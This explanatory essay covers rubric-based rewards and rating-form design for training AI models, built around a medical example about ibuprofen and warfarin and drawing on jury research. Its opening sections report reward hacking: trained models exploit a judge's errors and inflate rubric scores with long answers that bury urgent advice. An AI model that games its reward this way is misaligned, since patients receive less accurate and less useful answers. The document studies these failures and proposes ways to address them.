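In the first, the judge makes mistakes and the model learns to exploit them. When GPT-4o-mini judged medical answers during training, researchers checked the criteria it had newly begun to mark as met. A panel of three stronger AI models unanimously rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% later. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake, in about a third of cases, was to accept a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. A criterion such as "warns about bleeding and lists its symptoms" can lead to this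 mistake, and the question about the murder in Taxquet's trial had the same fault.

This casts some doubt on the earlier medical gains, because Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to test them. Those gains are probably at least partly real, though, because the model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini later lost only a quarter of its best improvement on HealthBench.

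In the second kind of reward hacking, the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model with the better judge. When the panel of three AI models used the rubric to compare its answers with the untrained model's, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers about one point more complete on a seven-point scale, but 0.9 points less accurate, 1.1 points less relevant and 2.9 points less concise.

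A likely cause is the balance of what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer about ibuprofen should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't vary this balance in an experiment, so the cause isn't proven. The panel that made the overall comparisons also wasn't made up of people, and human readers might mind the extra length less.

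### Is the sum to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to how the points are combined. The researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics, combining the points in a weighted sum, then had an AI judge score its answers in two ways. "Coverage" measures how much of the detailed rubric for each question an answer satisfies. "Appropriateness" uses separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, such as whether an answer states clearly that someone needs emergency care.

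The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of them was that the advice to see a doctor shouldn't be buried in a long text. In an earlier test, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points out of 100, while naming one more checklist item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3.

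They then kept the wording of the criteria the same and changed other parts of the method.

| How the model was trained | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

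Shorter answers hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Replacing the sum with either groups or an overall score did help, and the overall score worked at least as well as the groups. The paper's own method, which rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, reached 36.8.

A group of criteria that earns credit only if all of them are met works like the elements of a legal claim. Suppose the ibuprofen rubric puts the bleeding warning and the ban on false statements in one group, worth 1.9 points, and the other three criteria in another, worth 1.3. The long answer, which lacks the warning, loses all credit for the first group, and its reward falls from 0.69 to 0.41. The short answer, which has the warning, still gets 0.59 and now scores higher. But the groups have to be chosen with care. If the first group also included the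 advice to see a pharmacist, the short answer would get nothing, because it lacks that advice.

Changing how credit was summed recovered well under half of the lost appropriateness, so the problem named in the title applies to every version in the table. The researchers explain that credit from one group can still make up for failure in another, and that adding material is still rewarded. Another comparison in the paper casts more doubt on rubric training in general. A model trained only to imitate the example answers supplied with the medical rubrics scored 66.3 for appropriateness, higher than the untrained model and every model trained with a rubric reward.

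The damage also depended on the task. With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in general conversation, but rose by 16 in writing. Two AI judges given no rubric almost always preferred the trained model's writing. The researchers don't know why writing was different.

Other teams have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random during training, so the model can't keep adapting to the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that scores on some parts of a rubric fell while the total rose, so they compared answers with one another on each part separately. They also used overall preferences to find qualities the rubric had missed, and added those to the reward. In tests on conversation, science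 and medicine, their method generally produced better answers than training on a single reward or adding several rewards together.

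## What would a feedback form built on this evidence look like?

The form would ask raters about each requirement separately and then ask for an overall judgment. Raters could say that they don't know, and they would give a short reason for a few items. A random share of them would continue after an answer that normally ends the task. Some evidence supports each choice, though more of it comes from surveys and labelling experiments than from juries. The combination still needs testing, which a company could do with a few hundred raters.

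### How far do the jury findings carry over?

A real juror hears one case, sometimes for weeks, argues about it with the other jurors, and helps decide what happens to the people in the courtroom. A rater may judge two hundred answers in a day, usually alone and for pay, and the labels affect how a model treats people whose questions the rater never saw. Findings that depend on discussion, such as jurors correcting each other's mistakes about the law, therefore apply poorly to raters. Jury research also offers little evidence about the effects of making many judgments in a row.

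Mock jurors are closer to raters than real jurors are. Ross (2024) explains in *Mock juries, real trials* that researchers can hardly ever study live deliberation in criminal cases, so they rely on indirect methods. Most mock-jury studies include no deliberation, and many replace the trial with a short written description. That is a serious weakness for learning what happens in court, but it matters much less to an AI company, because someone who reads a page on a screen and ticks a box for two dollars is doing roughly a rater's job. The first experiment on the maid's case, which used solitary jurors, is therefore probably a better guide to labelling than the second, which used deliberating juries and is probably the better guide to trials.

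Mock jurors also know that the case is invented, so there is no correct answer about what happened, whereas the ibuprofen question has one. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) notes that survey researchers have found wording affects answers to opinion questions more than answers to factual ones. A form therefore probably shifts verdicts in an ambiguous defamation case more than it would shift judgments about a missing bleeding warning. If so, a company should expect a smaller effect than the drop from 76% to 38% for the maid.

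Different methods can also lead to opposite conclusions about juries. Ross describes two prominent bodies of British research on whether jurors believe myths about rape. Surveys of real jurors found that hardly any do, while a review of mostly mock-jury studies found overwhelming evidence that they do. Ross proposes having mock juries sit through real trials. Researchers did this at thirty English trials in the 1970s and soon afterwards at twelve in Illinois. Two of these "shadow juries" could watch the same trial and fill in different verdict forms, but with only two juries per trial, the data would accumulate very slowly.

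The general finding that the available answers affect decisions is better supported than the result of any one experiment. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries, both real and mock, and listed verdict options among the factors with consistent effects.

### Whose standard is the rater applying?

By law, jurors decide the case, but a rater's role is less clear. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that companies tend to mix up. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what the public thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the model behaves, because they represent the public.

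The raters' role affects how a company should choose and check them. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning their 2022 InstructGPT models to their own preferences, and they tended to reject rater applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This screening makes sense if raters are meant to apply the researchers' judgment, but it would defeat the purpose if the company wants to learn what the public thinks. OpenAI also told raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left them to guess whose idea of harmless to apply.

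Rating the ibuprofen answer involves more than one role. Whether the combination causes bleeding is a question of fact, while the right tone for a worried patient may depend on company policy or public taste. Coyne recommends separating these parts of the task and treating each differently. That is a reason to ask separate questions even if they don't make raters more accurate.

### The form for the ibuprofen answer

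The rater sees the patient's question, the model's answer and a single instruction to choose whichever option they think is more likely to be right, unless they lack the knowledge to judge.

| | Question | Choices | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the answer warn that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding? | Yes / No | Everyone |
| 2 | Is everything it states about the two medicines true? | Yes / No / I don't know enough to judge | Everyone who said yes to 1, and a random fifth of those who said no |
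| 3 | Does it tell the patient whether to take ibuprofen? | Yes / No | The same people as 2 |
| 4 | Copy the passage that matters most to your judgment, or write what is missing. | Text | Raters on a random tenth of items |
| 5 | Taking everything into account, is this answer acceptable for this patient? | Yes / Unsure, leaning yes / Unsure, leaning no / No / I don't know enough to judge | Everyone |

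The evidence for these choices varies a lot in quality.

| Choice | Finding behind it | Strength | What is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | In two labelling studies, raters agreed more about specific faults than about an overall judgment | Good for agreement, weaker for accuracy | That the extra agreement means better labels |
| Wording that names the facts | Jurors with fact-based questions applied the law better | Fairly good, and partly from real jurors | That raters would gain as much |
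| An overall question as well | DeepMind's raters found harms that no specific rule covered | Direct, but from one chatbot | That it should come last |
| "Leaning" kept apart from "don't know enough" | Tired people overuse "no opinion", and hesitant guesses still contain information | Good for each finding | That two options work better than one |
| A copied passage, before the overall judgment | Copying a passage made relevance labels more reliable, and judges who wrote reasons first were less biased | Moderate | That it helps when the fault is an omission, and that a tenth is enough |
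| Random continuation after a "no" | People change their answers to avoid follow-up questions | Good in surveys, thin in labelling | The remedy itself, and the share of a fifth |

An answer could warn about bleeding, get its facts right, tell the patient that ibuprofen is all right for a day or two, and then suggest skipping the warfarin on those days. It would pass questions 1 to 3, but following it could cause a blood clot. The rater could object only under question 5.

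*DxHF* (2025) offers more direct evidence that breaking up the material helps human raters. Its 160 paid raters compared pairs of AI answers, sometimes as ordinary text alone and sometimes with each answer also broken into single claims and matching claims linked. Their choices agreed with an existing set of human labels 66.3% of the time with the claims and 61.6% without them, though each comparison took about 18 seconds longer with the claims. The gain in agreement was larger among less certain raters. The raters still gave one overall preference, so the experiment supports splitting what people read more than splitting what they answer. One rater warned that a person could study the claims and never get an overall impression of the text, which is another argument for question 5.

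*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) gives a reason to be cautious about how much weight question 5 should have. The study compared people who judged online comments using written rules with people who looked at similar past decisions and marked which ones applied. In four of five groups, using past decisions raised accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points. But the improvement was statistically significant only when the marked cases determined the decision. When people marked the cases and then decided freely, they lost much of the benefit.

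The company should therefore let raters use question 5 to raise a new objection, but not to withdraw an earlier one. If a rater says "no" to question 1, 2 or 3, the company should reject the answer, even if the rater later calls it acceptable. If the rater says "yes" to those three but "no" to question 5, the company should send the answer to a pharmacist, because the rater may have noticed something the list leaves out. This rule suits medicine, but for travel tips it would reject too many decent answers.

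The "unsure" options need some defence because they give raters an easy way to avoid deciding. In the second experiment on the maid's case, 49 of the 220 jurors chose "unsure" before deliberating, and *Diverging Decisions?* reports that many unsure jurors still awarded her damages. They evidently had some opinion, which the two "leaning" options would record. Other people answer without having an opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A company can look for inconsistent raters by showing a few items twice, but it should find out why their answers differ before discarding their labels.

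### Continuing at random after a "no"

A rater who answers "no" to question 1 usually goes straight to question 5. A randomly chosen fifth of these raters also see questions 2 and 3. The computer makes the draw before the rater opens the item, so the draw can't depend on the answer or the rater's opinion of it.

Because the draw picks one in five, each rating it produces can stand for five. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 30 of the 60 safe medical answers with ratings were good, so the company calculated 50% when the truth was 60%. With random continuation, about six of the 30 without ratings would get one. If five of the six were good, the new estimate would be:

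(30 + 5 × 5) / (60 + 5 × 6) = 55 / 90 ≈ 61%

A pharmacist would still have to decide which flags were mistaken, but could check about 25 flagged answers instead of all 125. Six ratings are too few to rely on, since changing one would move the estimate by more than five points. The method works better on batches of ten thousand.

Weighting compensates for missing ratings, but it can't correct a false "no" that a rater gave to save time. The company could measure this effect by giving some raters a version of the form that doesn't let them stop early. If the raters who can stop early say "no" more often, the option to stop is changing the labels.

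Question 4 appears at random for a similar reason. If raters had to write an explanation only when they rejected, they would probably reject less, as they did in *Bias in the Loop*.

### Versions for other jobs

For a preference label, the rater would answer questions 1 to 3 about each of the two answers. Question 5 would become "Which answer is better for this patient, and by how much?", with ties allowed. The separate questions would show whether either answer is safe, which a preference alone can't. The form should have no early exit, because preferences between unsafe answers are useful too. If the company wants to know what the public likes, it should also keep the full split of votes and not dismiss raters for disagreeing.

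An oversight label needs a stricter standard when missing a danger could do serious harm. The questions could begin "Are you sure that", as New Zealand's question trails do, though it is an inference that the phrase would make raters more careful. Passing an answer should take as long as objecting to it. The company also has to decide how many objections are enough to reject an answer. Suppose three raters each catch 80% of unsafe answers, wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, and make their mistakes independently.

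| Rule | Unsafe answers that get through | Safe answers held back |
|---|---|---|
| At least two raters must object | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| One objection is enough | 0.8% | 14.3% |

Among 100 unsafe answers and 900 safe ones, the stricter rule would stop about ten more unsafe answers and hold back about 120 more safe ones. For a patient on warfarin, that is probably a good trade. At least one of the three should be a pharmacist, in case the others don't know about the interaction.

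The full form would take too long to use on every item in a low-budget, high-volume task. Suppose a short form with only question 5 takes 20 seconds and the full form takes 60. Judging 100,000 answers would take about 560 hours with the short form and 1,670 with the full one. Using the full form on a random 5% and the short form on the rest would take about 610 hours, and the company would still learn which faults its raters were overlooking. Some *DxHF* raters preferred the plain display for simple questions, so the short form may lose little on easy items.

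### An experiment with three forms

Kern and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the one a company would need. They randomly assigned 917 people to their five forms for labelling tweets as offensive or hateful. People called 51.6% of tweets offensive when both questions were on one screen, and 54.4% to 59.0% with the other four forms. The model trained on the one-screen labels was also the worst at recognising offensive language. But the tweets had no known right answers, so the researchers couldn't say which form produced the most accurate labels.

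Medical answers can have right answers. The company would assign each rater at random to one of three forms:

- **Holistic:** question 5 only.
- **Split:** questions 1 to 3 only, with the company combining the answers.
- **Combined:** questions 1 to 3, then question 5.

All three groups would read the same guidelines, including the list of requirements, so only the questions would differ. None of the forms would have an early exit or ask for reasons, so the company would avoid the problem in the second defamation experiment, which changed several things at once. Of the three groups, the first experiment lacked only the combined one.

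Pharmacists would write the answers in pairs, one sound and one with a single fault. Some faults should be subtle, such as a vague remark that ibuprofen "may affect other medicines". Others should fall outside the list, such as advice to skip warfarin. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used a simpler check, mixing into each rater's 20 items two test questions chosen because nearly everyone in an earlier group had agreed on them. Such questions catch careless raters, but they are probably too easy to reveal much difference between forms.

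The company would then compare the forms on five measures:

- **Accuracy**, separately for sound and faulty answers.
- **Agreement** on the final decision to accept or reject. It counts in a form's favour only if accuracy doesn't fall.
- **Time** per item. If the combined form takes half as long again, the same budget buys a third fewer labels.
- **Skipped items** and "don't know" answers, including whether they become more common late in a session.
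- **The quality of a model trained on each set of labels**, tested on new answers that pharmacists have judged. Testing it on labels from the same form would reward it for learning that form's mistakes.

For the last measure, the company should train several models on each set of labels, as Kern and colleagues did, because two training runs on identical labels can give different results. It should also compare the forms twice, once with equal numbers of labels and once with equal spending.

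### How many judgments would it take?

Suppose one form leads raters to approve 40% of the answers and another leads them to approve 50%. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference, known as 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The usual formula for the number of independent judgments per form is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.4)²

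The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The result rounds up to 385 judgments per form, or 1,155 for all three. Detecting a gap as large as the maid's would take only about 23 judgments per form, while detecting the 4.7-point gain in *DxHF* would take more than 1,600. *DxHF* could use fewer because each person tried both displays. That design wouldn't work here because raters who had used the checklist would remember it when they reached the holistic form.

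Twenty judgments by one rater are not independent. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide labelling error into the difficulty of the item, stable differences between raters, and passing lapses such as tiredness. A strict rater is strict on all twenty answers, so the twentieth adds less information than the first. If each rater makes m judgments and any two of them correlate at r, the company has to multiply 385 by:

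1 + (m − 1) × r

| Judgments per rater | Correlation | Judgments per form | Raters per form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 385 | 385 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 751 | 38 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 1,329 | 27 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 1,848 | 93 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 4,158 | 84 |

At a correlation of 0.20, having each rater judge 50 answers instead of 20 more than doubles the total number of judgments but saves only nine raters per form. Longer sessions also tire raters, and Kern and colleagues suspected that fatigue had lowered the quality of their raters' second batch of 50. The company could estimate the correlation with a small pilot before hiring all the raters.

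The three forms should use the same answers, so that a hard one affects every group alike. They should also use many answers, because a result based on ten, the number in *DxHF*, may not hold for others.

The 385 applies to the kind of answer the company cares about most. If the company cares most about faulty answers, and these make up ten of each rater's twenty answers, a correlation of 0.20 means that each form needs 108 raters, or 324 in total. Comparing every form with every other takes three comparisons, each of which could produce a false alarm by chance. A standard strict enough to allow for that would raise the total to 432 raters.
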